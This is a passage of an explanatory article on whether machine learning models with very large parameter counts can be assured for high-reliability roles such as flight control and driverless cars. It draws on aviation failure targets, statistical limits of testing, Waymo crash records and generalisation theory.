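# Machine learning in high-reliability systems and the argument from large parameter counts

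## High-reliability roles and the argument against models with many parameters

A high-reliability role is a function whose failure could cause grave harm and whose builders must show in advance that failures will be extremely rare. Aircraft flight controls, reactor shutdown systems and automatic train protection are standard examples. Engineers have long filled these roles with mechanical parts, electronics and hand-written software, and have developed practices for justifying each system before it enters service, a process they call assurance.

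In machine learning, developers choose a general mathematical form with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, and an algorithm sets those numbers from data. The largest models have billions or trillions of parameters. A recurring argument is that this alone makes such a model unfit for high-reliability roles, because nobody can test it, prove it correct or understand it well enough to vouch for it. The argument starts from real engineering constraints, but it conflates several difficulties, only some of which come from size.

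### The target in aviation

The best-known number comes from commercial aviation. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), an advisory circular from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), explains how manufacturers can show that an airliner's systems are safe. It sorts failure conditions by severity and sets a permitted frequency for each class. A failure condition is a state of the aircraft that endangers or burdens the people on or near it, such as the loss of all pitch control. It can result from one or more broken parts or design mistakes.

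| Class of failure condition | Typical effect | Permitted average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slight loss of safety margin | About 10⁻³ or less |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin, possible injuries | About 10⁻⁵ or less |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a small number of people | About 10⁻⁷ or less |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | About 10⁻⁹ or less |

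A rate of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour is one occurrence in a billion hours. Under the FAA's standard, the condition should not be expected to occur during the entire life of all aircraft of the type. If 1,000 aircraft each fly 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, the fleet accumulates 90 million hours. At a rate of exactly 10⁻⁹ per hour, the chance that the condition occurs at least once in that time is about 9 percent.

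The International Federation of Airworthiness explains how the limit for each failure condition is calculated. The overall objective is less than one system-caused accident in 10 million flight hours. A typical large aircraft is assumed to have 100 failure conditions that could cause a fatal accident, so each is allowed a hundredth of the total, or less than one in a billion flight hours. Both inputs are round figures. The FAA traces its values to the Concorde programme and has kept them because the safety record achieved with them has been acceptable.

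So the target applies to a failure condition of the aircraft, not to a piece of software. Individual parts may fail far more often. One worked example in the FAA's circular pairs a part that fails once in 100,000 hours with another that fails once in a million hours and is checked every ten hours. For a flight of two and a half hours, the probabilities are 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁵. Their product is 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ per flight, or 10⁻¹⁰ per flight hour, although neither part alone averages close to a billion hours between failures. Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if the two failures are independent. The FAA counts any set of failures that the manufacturer cannot show to be independent as a single failure, and a single failure must not be able to cause a catastrophe.

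Software does not fit this scheme well. A bearing wears out at a rate that engineers can measure, whereas a mistake in a program is present from the start and causes a failure whenever an input triggers it. The FAA applies its probability figures only to contributors that are "statistically controllable". For complex systems, which nobody can test exhaustively, it instead accepts development assurance, which is planned work to find and correct errors in the requirements, design and implementation, with more rigour where the consequences are worse. Hand-written flight software therefore enters service because it was developed through a disciplined process, not because anyone has measured a failure rate of one in a billion hours. Rejecting a learned component for lack of such a measurement holds it to a standard that conventional software has never met. It would be fairer to ask whether anything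 can provide the assurance for a learned component that this process provides for code.

### Why the unit matters

Aviation engineers measure failures per flight hour. A reactor shutdown system sits idle most of the time, so engineers often measure its failures per demand. Machine-learning researchers usually report errors per example, and comparing their figures directly with the others causes confusion because the units differ.

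A camera model that labels 30 frames a second makes 108,000 decisions an hour. To meet the aviation target of one error in a billion hours, it would need an error rate of about 9 × 10⁻¹⁵ per frame. An error rate of one in a billion per frame would produce an error about every 9,300 hours, or a little over a year of continuous running.

Even this conversion assumes that every wrong frame is a dangerous failure, which is rarely true. Suppose instead that the model gets 5 percent of frames wrong but causes harm only after 15 wrong frames in a row, or half a second of video. If errors were independent, the probability that any given 15 frames in a row were all wrong would be 0.05¹⁵, about 3 × 10⁻²⁰, and the model would easily beat the aviation target. But successive frames show almost the same scene, and a model that misses a pedestrian in one frame will probably miss the same pedestrian in the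 next. In the extreme case, one misread scene makes all 15 frames wrong, and requiring 15 errors in a row gives no protection. A per-frame error rate is therefore nearly useless unless we also know how the errors cluster and how the rest of the system handles them.

The most quoted statement of the reliability gap comes from the US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a study by a committee of engineers and computer scientists. An error rate of 5 percent counts as excellent on ImageNet, a benchmark of labelled photographs, while current standards and validation techniques enable critical subsystems to have failure rates below 10⁻⁹. The committee judged the gap "essentially impossible to bridge through statistical learning alone". In *Making machine learning safer in high stakes settings*, a National Academies article about the study, committee chair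 George Pappas said that people in machine learning may be happy with 95 or 97 percent accuracy, while safety engineers would like errors of 10⁻⁹.

The comparison is fair as a remark about two engineering cultures but loose as a measurement. It sets a rate per photograph against a figure that safety engineers normally count per hour of operation, and many ImageNet mistakes, such as confusing two breeds of dog, would hurt nobody. (The committee's "99.99999999 percent" also has one nine too many for 10⁻⁹.) There is still a gap, probably a wide one, but its size can't be calculated from those two numbers.

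### Learned components and their parameters

Most of the models in dispute are neural networks. A network consists of simple units arranged in layers, and each unit takes some numbers x₁ to xₙ and computes

f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b).

Here f is a fixed, simple function, such as one that replaces negative values with zero. The weights w and the offset b are the parameters. The outputs of one layer become the inputs of the next, and the last layer produces the answer, such as a label, a steering angle, or the next word of a sentence.

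Training sets the parameters. Developers define a loss function, a formula that measures how wrong the network's answers are on the training data. The algorithm then works out, for every parameter, how a small change would affect the loss L, and moves each one a little in the direction that lowers it:

w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w,

where η is a small step size. It repeats this over the data many times. No engineer picks any individual value, and no individual value corresponds to a requirement that somebody wrote down. Low loss on the training data is also no promise about new data. The National Academies' committee points out that statistical guarantees for new data do exist, but that they rest on assumptions which practice violates.

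Neural networks vary enormously in parameter count. A small control network that takes five measurements, passes them through six layers of 50 units and scores five possible manoeuvres has 13,305 parameters (300 going into its first layer, 12,750 between the six layers and 255 going into its output). Singapore Management University's *Big data big decisions how machine learning revolutionising industries* gives 256 million for the weather forecasting model Pangu-Weather and 175 billion for the language model ChatGPT. Kimi K2, a language model that the Chinese company Moonshot released for public download in July 2025, has about a trillion, some 75 million times as many as the control network. "Neural networks in safety-critical systems" can refer to networks at either end of this range, and an argument about parameter counts ought to treat small and large networks differently.

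Whether engineers can specify what a component must do depends on its task, not on how many parameters it has. Development assurance starts from requirements, and the National Academies' committee observes that the established techniques for software do not generally suit components that were not built from a specification. Nobody has stated exactly, in terms of pixels, what a pedestrian looks like, so a pedestrian detector with 13,305 parameters would lack a specification just as surely as one with a billion. Engineers can, however, write down a good part of what a collision-avoidance network with five inputs must do.

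### How the argument developed

Suspicion of neural networks in safety work predates large models. *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems*, a post that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published in August 2013, collects earlier statements of it. Whitby (1996) wrote that developers can test a neural network on many cases but will not typically learn exactly how it works. Rodvold (1999) wrote that developers learn little about why a network produced a result by inspecting its parameters. Kurd (2005) described a network's behaviour as "scattered across its weights and links". Nusser (2009) wrote that however accurate a network is on the available data, it is not feasible to prove that it performs well on every possible combination of inputs.

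These writers objected to the way a network stores what it has learned, with no single weight standing for anything a person would recognise. Size can hardly have been the original complaint, since most networks of that period were tiny by present standards. In its post, MIRI raises scale only as an open question. A system of 200 logical rules may be easier to inspect than a probabilistic model with 200 nodes, but it is unclear whether that would still be true with 100,000 of each. MIRI also notes that a probabilistic model with hundreds of nodes that match no human concept may be no easier to read than a large neural network.

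*Long-Term and Short-Term Challenges to Ensuring the Safety of AI Systems* (Steinhardt, 2015), an essay by a doctoral student in machine learning, brings parameter counts into the argument explicitly. It describes trained models as opaque, monolithic, fragile and poorly understood. Only the opacity is tied directly to size: many models have "hundreds of thousands of parameters", which makes their predictions hard to follow. The essay blames the fragility on training, which fits a model to one particular source of data. For example, a program for recognising names in text scored 92 percent on one collection of documents and 58 percent on another that looked much the same. Steinhardt thought these defects arose because the field's methods were "not mature enough", which leaves room for better methods to fix them.

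The Future of Life Institute's *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI* (2015) reaches a similar position from theory. Its section on verification considers guarantees of the form "with probability at least 1 − δ, the model's error is at most ε". Such guarantees exist mostly for simplified settings where training examples come independently from one unchanging source, and even there they need "prohibitively large sample sizes" to be meaningful. This discussion does not mention parameter counts. The survey concludes that much work remains before anyone can have high confidence in a learning system. It adds that the best route to such confidence for large, complex AI systems may be engineering standards more than formal proof. By 2019 the complaint was also common in government laboratories. Mittu, of the US Naval Research Laboratory, called building deep networks largely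 an art, with very few scientific methods for understanding when they will fail.

The National Academies' study is the most authoritative recent statement on the subject. Besides the statistical character of learning, its committee lists four obstacles: models cannot be trusted on inputs unlike their training data, they have difficulty recognising such inputs, their internals are hard to understand, and small deliberate changes to an image can cause gross mistakes. In its example, a barely visible change makes AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, label a school bus an ostrich. The committee connects only the difficulty of understanding the internals with the number of parameters. It traces the mistakes on altered images to the large number of pixels, and the trouble with unfamiliar inputs partly to the same cause and partly to unsystematic data collection. A model with fewer parameters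 would change neither the number of pixels nor the way the data were collected.

Carchidi (2026) extends the committee's finding in *Making Machine Learning Safe for the World*, a policy report for the New Lines Institute in Washington. Carchidi's standard is a performance guarantee, which means that a model gives accurate answers and gives the same answer each time it receives the same input. State-of-the-art models do neither to the needed degree. The main evidence is a set of tests by researchers at Arizona State University on block-stacking puzzles. OpenAI's o1-preview solved 97.8 percent of the standard puzzles but only 23.63 percent of those that needed at least 20 steps. Fast Downward, a conventional planning program, solved all of them and guarantees that its answers are correct.

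o1-preview dates from September 2024, and its score is a poor guide to what models can do now. The contrast with Fast Downward has aged better, because a higher score would still not be a guarantee. Carchidi also cites the defence analyst Mary Cummings, who would bar generative AI from any part in controlling weapons, and recommends that the US government coordinate $1.5 billion of investment over five years in neuro-symbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit rules.

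Size plays a small part in Carchidi's case too. Carchidi argues mainly that machine learning relies on statistical association, and discusses large networks mainly because they are opaque. The report also contains evidence that the worry about reliability does not depend on learning. Hand-coded symbolic systems were central to a Pentagon computing programme whose critics warned in 1984 of a "fundamental limit" on the reliability of AI systems, which were prone to act inappropriately in situations their designers had not anticipated.

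### The four premises

None of these authors sets out the whole case against large models step by step. Assembled from their objections, it runs as follows.

1. A high-reliability role leaves room for only extremely rare failures.
2. Testing alone cannot show that failures are so rare, so the confidence must come from learning theory, from proof or from engineers' understanding of the model.
3. A very large number of parameters defeats learning theory, proof and understanding alike.
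4. Nothing outside the model can make up for this.

If all four premises hold, very large models should not be used in high-reliability roles. The argument depends on all of them, and some are better supported than others.

The requirement that failures be rare is strict in aviation and less strict elsewhere. Functional safety engineers grade systems by safety integrity level, from 1 for the least critical to 4 for the most. According to the National Academies, the traffic lights at a road junction could require level 1 and an airliner's electronic flight controls level 4. A model unsuitable for flight controls might be adequate for traffic lights.

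It is hard to dispute that testing falls short at the highest reliability levels, where a single unit would need more than 100,000 years to accumulate a billion hours. The list of alternatives in the same premise is more doubtful, because it omits the disciplined development process used to get conventional flight software approved. Defenders of the argument can reply that this process works because engineers can check code against requirements, which is a kind of understanding. The reply has force, but it bases the argument on the lack of a specification rather than the number of parameters.

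The premise about size is the argument's most ambitious, because it combines separate claims about theory, proof and understanding. Known statistical bounds might not cover large models even though some limited property of them can be proved, or proof might fail while engineers learn to understand the models' internals well enough. One view from the philosophy of science holds that a model with so many parameters embodies too many assumptions for anyone to estimate its reliability properly. Theory, proof or understanding alone would be enough to defend using a large model, provided it could justify the confidence that the role requires.

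A successful proof would also have limits. As the Future of Life Institute's survey explains, it shows that a system's behaviour meets certain requirements if the environment meets certain assumptions. The assumptions may be false in the real world, and the requirements may be the wrong ones. Fox made much the same point in 1993, in a passage that MIRI quotes, when he wrote that formal methods are only as sound as the specifier's ability to anticipate the conditions of use. This limit applies to every component, whether or not it was trained.

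The last premise is hard to reconcile with ordinary safety engineering. The FAA tells designers to assume that any single element will fail on any given flight, and to design the rest of the aircraft so that the failure is survivable. The same approach to a learned component would add a separate, simpler guard to check the model's output, and the computer scientists Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby would base most of their confidence in the system on that guard. The National Academies' committee qualified its verdict with the word "alone", and called for systems designed to make decisions under substantial perceptual uncertainty. The premise has some force where no simple guard exists. For example, a guard can't reliably overrule a model that reports an empty road unless it can determine for itself whether the road is empty.

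The evidence needed to overturn the argument depends on how much it claims. On a strong reading, a very large model is unsuitable for a high-reliability role in principle, and no future method could justify its use. One sound counterexample would refute that. On a weak reading, nobody yet has an adequate method, which is a claim about the present state of engineering and could stop being true within five years. Steinhardt and the Future of Life Institute's survey both support the weak reading. Carchidi leans towards the strong one, at least for machine learning in its present form, but expects that research could change the technology enough for it to qualify. The National Academies' committee comes close to saying that statistical learning by itself is unsuitable in principle, but its research agenda assumes that engineers can build safe systems with learned parts. None of them defends the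 strong reading on the grounds of parameter count.

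## What testing and service records can show about rare failures

The claim that testing alone cannot show failures to be rare enough comes from a short calculation. Suppose a component fails at a constant average rate of λ per hour, and each failure happens independently of the others. The chance that it runs for T hours without failing is e^(−λT). Now suppose a tester sees no failure in T hours and wants to rule out every rate of r or worse. If the true rate were exactly r, a clean run could still happen by luck, with probability e^(−rT). To hold that risk to 5 percent, the tester needs

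e^(−rT) = 0.05, which gives T = ln(20)/r ≈ 3/r.

To support a claim with 95 percent confidence that a component fails less than r times per hour, it must run for about 3/r hours without failing. The same rule works for systems that act on demand, so 30,000 successful demands in a row support a claim of fewer than one failure in 10,000. For 99 percent confidence, the requirement rises to 4.6/r. If the component fails once during the test, 95 percent confidence requires about 4.7/r hours in total.

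The 95 percent describes the method rather than any one component, and means that a tester who always follows the rule will pass a component with a failure rate of r or worse at most one time in 20.

For the aviation target of one failure in a billion hours, the rule requires 3 billion failure-free hours. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need a thousand years to accumulate them. Testing can support more modest claims. A target of one failure in 100,000 hours requires 300,000 failure-free hours, which 100 units running round the clock would accumulate in about four months.

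### The case against testing, as first made about ordinary software

The best-known arguments about this limit concerned hand-written programs. In one of them, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA considered a system whose chance of failing during a ten-hour mission must be no more than 10⁻⁹. A system that just meets this requirement fails about once every 10 billion hours on average. With ten copies running at once, the average wait for one failure would be about 114,000 years, and with 10,000 copies it would be about 114 years.

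Butler and Finelli then examined the available shortcuts. One is to fix each bug as it appears, plot how the failure rate falls, and extrapolate. In one experimental program, the chance of failure per input fell from 0.98 to less than 0.001 over the first six bugs. They extended the curve and estimated that the program would meet the target after its programmers removed 23 bugs. But testing finds the common bugs early and leaves the rare ones. At ten inputs a second, finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years.

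Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, found the same diminishing returns in a command and control system. After 40 failures, the total testing time was 22 times the average time to failure the system had reached by then, and after 130 failures it was 70 times. They also cited data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

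Another shortcut is redundancy, in which three teams write separate versions of a program and the system follows the majority. Suppose each version is wrong on one execution in a million and the program runs once a second. Butler and Finelli calculated that if the versions fail independently, the system fails with a probability of about 10⁻⁸ per hour. If all three fail on exactly the same inputs, the probability is 0.0036 per hour, more than 300,000 times higher. To find out which figure is closer, a tester has to measure how often versions fail together, but those joint failures are as rare as the system failures that were already too rare to measure. In a test of less reliable software, Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that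 some inputs are harder than others, so if one version fails on an input, the others are more likely to fail on it too.

Butler and Finelli found an exception. A system that receives only one input a month, and that engineers can test in a tenth of a second per input, needs only 16 days of testing. The testing time depends on how many decisions the system makes in service and how fast a tester can reproduce them. A flight control system takes ten or more inputs a second, so testing it at that speed would save no time.

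Littlewood and Strigini also asked what an observer should believe after a clean test. They used Bayesian statistics, in which a person starts with beliefs about the unknown failure rate and revises them as data arrive. For someone who starts with no opinion and then sees t₀ hours without failure, the probability of a further t hours without failure is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

Setting t equal to t₀ gives one half. A thousand hours without failure therefore justify only an even chance of another thousand, and justifying an even chance of surviving the next billion hours takes a billion hours without failure.

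A good record with earlier products gives only limited confidence in the next one. If a development method has met its target in all of n previous projects, the same reasoning gives a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2) that it will succeed again. After ten successes out of ten, there is still one chance in 12 that the next product will miss the target. Littlewood and Strigini wrote that even if engineers built an ultra-reliable system, "we would not know of our achievement" until it had been in use for a very long time.

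In a 2011 newsletter article, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, they concluded that their basic message was still valid. Fast computers could by then simulate far more testing than had been practical in 1990, but it was now doubtful whether the simulation and the program that judges each result were completely trustworthy. They also objected to readers who credited them with a universal limit, such as one failure in 10,000 demands. In their view, the limit depends on the system and the evidence available about it, and changes with technology.

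### What earlier evidence can add

Test results are rarely the only evidence. Engineers may also have reviewed the design or proved some of its properties, and a Bayesian calculation can take that into account. But an ordinary calculation needs a probability for every possible failure rate, which no expert can honestly supply. In *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) expect expert judgement to remain important in such claims and look for a formal way to handle it cautiously. In conservative Bayesian inference, the expert makes one limited statement, and the calculation uses the worst case for everything the statement leaves open.

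Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, give a rule of thumb. Suppose a careful review leaves engineers 95 percent sure that a system contains no faults at all, and it then runs for n hours without failing. It is now likely to run for another 10n. To see why, let y be the chance that a faulty version would have survived the n hours of testing. The probability of surviving the next 10n hours is

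(0.95 + 0.05 y¹¹) / (0.95 + 0.05 y).

In the worst case, where y ≈ 0.78, the probability of survival is still about 96 percent. For an observer who starts with no opinion, it would be 1 in 11, or about 9 percent. Nearly all of the improvement comes from the review, because someone who is 95 percent sure that a system has no faults is already at least 95 percent sure, before any testing, that it will survive any period.

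Testing lowers the estimated risk more when the remaining doubt includes the possibility that the system is very unreliable. Suppose an expert is 99 percent sure that a shutdown system fails on fewer than one demand in 100,000. In the worst case, the other 1 percent is the probability that the system never works, so the chance that the next demand fails is about 1 percent. A thousand successful demands virtually eliminate that possibility and lower the worst-case chance of failure to about 1.4 in 100,000. By the 3/r rule, a tester with no prior evidence would need more than 200,000 successful demands to claim a rate that low.

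Bloomfield and Rushby also describe a way to gather the evidence in stages. In its first year a new system exists in only a few copies, so its builders might need confidence for 100,000 hours instead of a billion. With strong prior evidence, 10,000 hours of testing would be enough. Each year of service without failure then supports a claim about the next year. They accept that early users bear more risk, and that the scheme fails without good reasons for confidence at the start.

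Those reasons are hard to supply for learned components. A short, carefully reviewed program might conceivably have no faults, but that possibility is ruled out for a pedestrian detector that has already missed pedestrians in testing. Its builders could still argue that dangerous failures of the whole vehicle are rare, but they would need evidence beyond the test results. For conventional software, that evidence comes from thoroughly understanding the software, which Bloomfield and Rushby think is currently infeasible for machine learning.

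### Why the number of parameters does not enter

The 3/r rule relates a target failure rate to an amount of failure-free testing, regardless of what is inside the component. If the control network with 13,305 parameters and a language model with a trillion each pass 30,000 fresh test cases without a failure, the rule gives both the same bound of one failure in 10,000 demands, each on its own task. The same would be true of a hand-written program or a mechanical relay. Each trial costs more to run on a larger model, but the number of trials does not change.

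The test cases must be fresh, meaning that the developers did not use them to train, adjust or choose the model. Suppose a team tries 100 candidate models on the same cases and keeps one that passes. There are then up to 100 chances for a bad model to pass by luck, so the team needs ln(2,000)/r test cases, or about 7.6/r, instead of 3/r to hold the overall risk at 5 percent. Training amounts to a search through a vast number of candidates, so bounds computed from the training data depend on a model's complexity, unlike bounds computed from fresh tests.

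The premise that testing cannot establish the required failure rate is therefore sound for the most demanding roles, but it gives no reason to prefer a small model to a large one, because it applies equally to any component that engineers judge only from the outside. An opponent of large models has to show separately that size removes the other sources of confidence. Where the required rate is modest enough to test, engineers can establish it even for a huge, completely opaque model in the same way as for any other component.

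### What the bound assumes

The calculation holds only if the test resembles service. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that, for a valid statistical test, engineers must draw the cases at random from an accurate profile of real use, and that running the system "randomly" does not achieve this. A small omission can invalidate the result. Suppose a vehicle spends 1 percent of its working hours in snow, where it fails once every 1,000 hours, but the test fleet never drove in snow. The vehicle's overall failure rate is at least one in 100,000 hours, even if the fleet has driven billions of hours in clear weather.

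The trials must also be independent. Thirty thousand video frames of one street count as far fewer than 30,000 trials, because errors tend to cluster within a scene. Running a deterministic program twice on the same input adds no information. For the same reason, a thousand copies of a program provide a thousand times as much testing as one copy only if they run in different situations.

Someone also has to recognise each failure, which is a problem for learned components that lack an exact specification. If they miss half of the failures, the required amount of failure-free operation doubles to 6/r.

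Finally, the component must stay the same. Littlewood and Strigini noted that there is no limit to how much worse a bad repair can make a program, and they saw no way to gain confidence in a repair except to run the program for a long time afterwards. Programmers can sometimes confine a code change to one module and argue that the rest is unaffected. That argument is harder to make after retraining, which usually changes every parameter a little, in small networks as well as large ones. Strictly, the count of failure-free hours goes back to zero after a change, and the old evidence can be applied to the new version only if there is reason to think the two behave alike.

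### Driving, where the bar is lower

The safety standard set by human drivers is much easier to meet than the one for airliners. In 2013, US road crashes killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. At an average of 25 miles an hour, that is about 2.7 × 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour, about 270 times the rate the FAA permits for a catastrophic failure condition.

Kalra and Paddock (2016) found in *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report, that test driving could not establish the safety of driverless cars in advance. They applied the failure-free rule to miles instead of hours. To show with 95 percent confidence that driverless cars kill no more people per mile than human drivers, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars running day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to drive that far.

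That minimum assumes perfect results. If a fleet's true fatality rate were 20 percent below the human one, its developers would need to drive about 11 billion miles, which would take roughly 500 years, to have an 80 percent chance of demonstrating an improvement at 95 percent confidence. Less severe outcomes are much easier to study because they are more common. The failure-free figure is 3.9 million miles for reported injuries and 1.6 million for reported crashes.

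Fleets have since grown far beyond a hundred cars. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver by the end of June 2026, nearly the RAND distance. It compares its crashes with those average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas.

| Outcome | Crashes expected from human drivers | Waymo crashes | Reduction | 95% interval for the reduction |
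|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |

The counts are calculated from the percentages and differences that Waymo publishes. The intervals around them use the exact Poisson method that Waymo uses for crash rates. They treat the human benchmark as error-free, so they cover only random variation in Waymo's own crashes.

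Waymo builds the benchmark from police reports and traffic volumes in the counties where it operates. The benchmark leaves out freeways, gives more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo's cars drive most, and counts every crash regardless of fault. Police never hear of about 32 percent of injury crashes, so Waymo scales up the human injury figure. That correction is uncertain, but without it the expected number of injury crashes would be about 696, and the reduction would still be 74 percent. Waymo does not adjust for time of day, and its human average includes drunk and distracted drivers, which makes it easier to beat than a sober, attentive driver would be.

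Peer-reviewed and independent studies also found that Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers. eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good* reports the headline results of Waymo's peer-reviewed study of 56.7 million miles, including 85 percent fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries. In July 2026 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers, published its own comparison, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*. It found 64 crashes serious enough to report to the police over about 50 million driverless miles. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. Applying the same Poisson method to the 64 crashes gives a range of about 60 to 76 percent for the reduction. Crashes with injuries were 81 percent less frequent,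 close to Waymo's own figure.

The evidence that this fleet outperforms the average human driver is therefore strong for injuries but not for deaths. Waymo's table combines deaths with serious injuries, and deaths alone are too rare to support a comparison. At the 2013 national rate, human drivers would have caused only about three deaths over 271.3 million miles. Even with no deaths, that mileage would fall just short of the RAND threshold, and a single death would raise the threshold to about 435 million miles.

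A fleet with 95 percent fewer serious crashes than human drivers would probably not kill more people than they do, since deaths and serious injuries tend to come from the same kinds of collision. But this conclusion about deaths is inferred from a different outcome, and a rare fault that usually killed someone could greatly increase deaths while barely changing the injury count.

These records also describe whole vehicles in traffic, so they cannot give a failure rate for the learned components. Understanding AI, a technology newsletter, reviewed 45 of Waymo's most serious crashes when the fleet had driven 96 million miles. The crash that was most clearly Waymo's fault happened because a wheel came off. The records also fall well short of aviation's standard. At an average of 25 miles an hour, 271.3 million miles take about 10.9 million hours, so the fleet had one crash with a serious injury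 or death per 3.6 million hours, regardless of fault. The FAA allows a single hazardous failure condition, the second most severe class, about once in 10 million hours. The comparison is loose, but it shows that one of the largest driverless records covers barely enough hours to address the hazardous class and too few to address the most severe class, catastrophic failures.

### New software and new cities

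The 271.3 million miles combine driving by many versions of Waymo's software. The company had passed 220 million miles by the end of March 2026, according to Waymo's June 2026 blog post, so it drove about 50 million in the following three months. A version that ran on every car for that whole quarter would have a record of only about 50 million miles.

This matters more for rare outcomes than for common ones. At Waymo's usual rate, a version would have about 34 injury crashes in 50 million miles, so a doubling of the rate would stand out clearly. It would have fewer than one crash with a serious injury or death, so a doubling there could easily go unnoticed. Human drivers would cause an average of about half a death over the same distance, so the mileage of a single version provides almost no evidence about deaths.

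Before each software release, Waymo judges readiness with a separate set of methods and a safety case, a structured argument with supporting evidence, rather than relying on this record. Afterwards, it uses the crash data to check that process. This fits the logic of the bound, because new software has no service record to justify its first day of service.

Moving to another city raises a similar problem. Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles account for 89 percent of Waymo's miles, so they dominate any overall average. In Atlanta the company reports 100 percent fewer crashes with serious injury or death, but its cars had driven only 8.6 million miles there, over which human drivers would have had about two such crashes. By the 3/r rule, zero crashes in 8.6 million miles rules out only rates above 0.35 per million. The human rate is 0.22, so on Atlanta's data alone, the cars could be worse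 than human drivers.

IIHS also found large differences between cities. Waymo's rate of police-reportable crashes was 76 percent below the human rate in Phoenix, 35 percent below it in San Francisco, and 4 percent above it in Austin, though the Austin sample was small. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that inconsistent judgements about which crashes are reportable could explain the San Francisco result. Waymo's own figures show 90 percent fewer injury crashes there.

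Anyone who expects the overall average to hold in a new city assumes that its streets and weather resemble those of the old cities in the ways that matter to the software. That may be reasonable for another warm American city with similar roads, but not for a city with regular snow, since none of the five cities in Waymo's data gets appreciable snow. The quickest way to find out whether the average holds is to watch the new fleet closely, but CollisionWeek's *IIHS Finds Waymo Driverless Vehicles Crash 68% Less Often Than Human Drivers* (2026) reports that IIHS considers the federal monitoring system inadequate to track a large-scale expansion.

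## What the number of parameters says about a model

Testing can give confidence in a model, and the bound it provides doesn't depend on the model's size. Another possible source of confidence is learning theory, which tries to predict a model's error on new data from its error on the training data. The difference between these two errors, when both sets of data come from the same source, is the generalisation gap. Opponents of large models argue that with enough parameters the gap could be any size, so a low training error proves nothing about the error on new data.

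### Why a perfect fit can be worthless

If a straight line, which has only two parameters, passes close to ten measured points, the underlying relationship is probably close to linear. A polynomial with ten coefficients can pass exactly through any ten points with different x-values, even if their heights are random numbers, so its perfect fit gives no reason to expect a good prediction for an eleventh. An overparameterised neural network has more parameters than it needs to fit its training data exactly, so a perfect fit seems to give no reason to expect good predictions from it either.

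Classical theory measures the capacity of a whole class of models, such as all the networks that one architecture can represent. The best-known measure, the VC dimension, is the largest number d of examples to which members of the class can assign every possible pattern of yes-or-no labels. For n training examples, the gap between the error rates on training data and new data is at most about √(d ln n / n), up to a constant. In neural networks, d generally grows with the number of parameters. Once d exceeds n, this bound is above 1, and it is called "vacuous" because no error rate can exceed 1 anyway. Another measure, Rademacher complexity, is based on how closely the class can match random labels, and it also gives a vacuous bound for any class that can match them perfectly.

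Capacity-based bounds on the gap between training and test error are looser for model classes that can represent more functions, as Wilson (2025) explains in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*. When a bound is too loose to be informative, the gap may still be small, but capacity alone cannot prove it.

### Random labels and double descent

By the 2010s, networks with far more parameters than training examples were predicting well. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2017), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues tested how much such networks could memorise by training standard image classifiers on random labels. The networks still fitted the training set almost perfectly, but they did no better than chance on new images, since the labels were unrelated to the images. They also fitted images with shuffled pixels and images of pure noise. When the researchers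 randomised only some of the labels, the error on new images rose steadily with the proportion randomised.

The experiment used the same architecture, number of parameters and training settings for true and random labels. Random guessing among ten classes gives an error of 90 percent, so the same network could have a small gap between training and test error on the true labels and a gap of about 90 percentage points on the random ones. No formula based on the number of parameters alone can predict both results. A low training error therefore does not show that a model is reliable, and a large number of parameters does not show that it is unreliable.

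*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains why large networks cannot be defended as simple in practice on the grounds that training only ever reaches a small, simple part of the class. If that were so, the gap between training error and error on new data would be small. On random labels, error on new data must be high, so training error would have to be high too, but it was almost zero. Training can evidently reach complicated models when fitting the data requires them, so a better explanation has to look at the particular model that a particular dataset produces. Zhang and colleagues concluded that nobody had yet found "a precise formal measure under which these enormous models are simple", and they kept to that view in a 2021 restatement, *Understanding Deep Learning (Still) Requires Rethinking Generalization*.

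Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2019), in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, found that as a model grows, its error on new data falls, rises, then falls again. The first fall and the rise match the textbook account, in which the model captures more of the real pattern and then starts to fit noise. The second fall comes once the model grows past the point where it fits the training data exactly. They called this "double descent" and found it across many models and datasets. Wilson dates the first description to 1989 or earlier.

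Ordinary linear equations with n measurements and d unknown coefficients show the same effect. When d is well below n, the model can't fit every measurement and has to average out the noise. When d equals n, there is usually exactly one solution, and it fits all the noise, however large its coefficients must be. When d is larger than n, infinitely many solutions fit, and the standard method picks the one with the smallest coefficients. Adding coefficients gives more solutions to choose from, so the smallest one can become smaller and less erratic.

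Wilson therefore prefers a count of the parameters that the data really determine, called the effective dimension:

N_eff = Σ λᵢ / (λᵢ + α).

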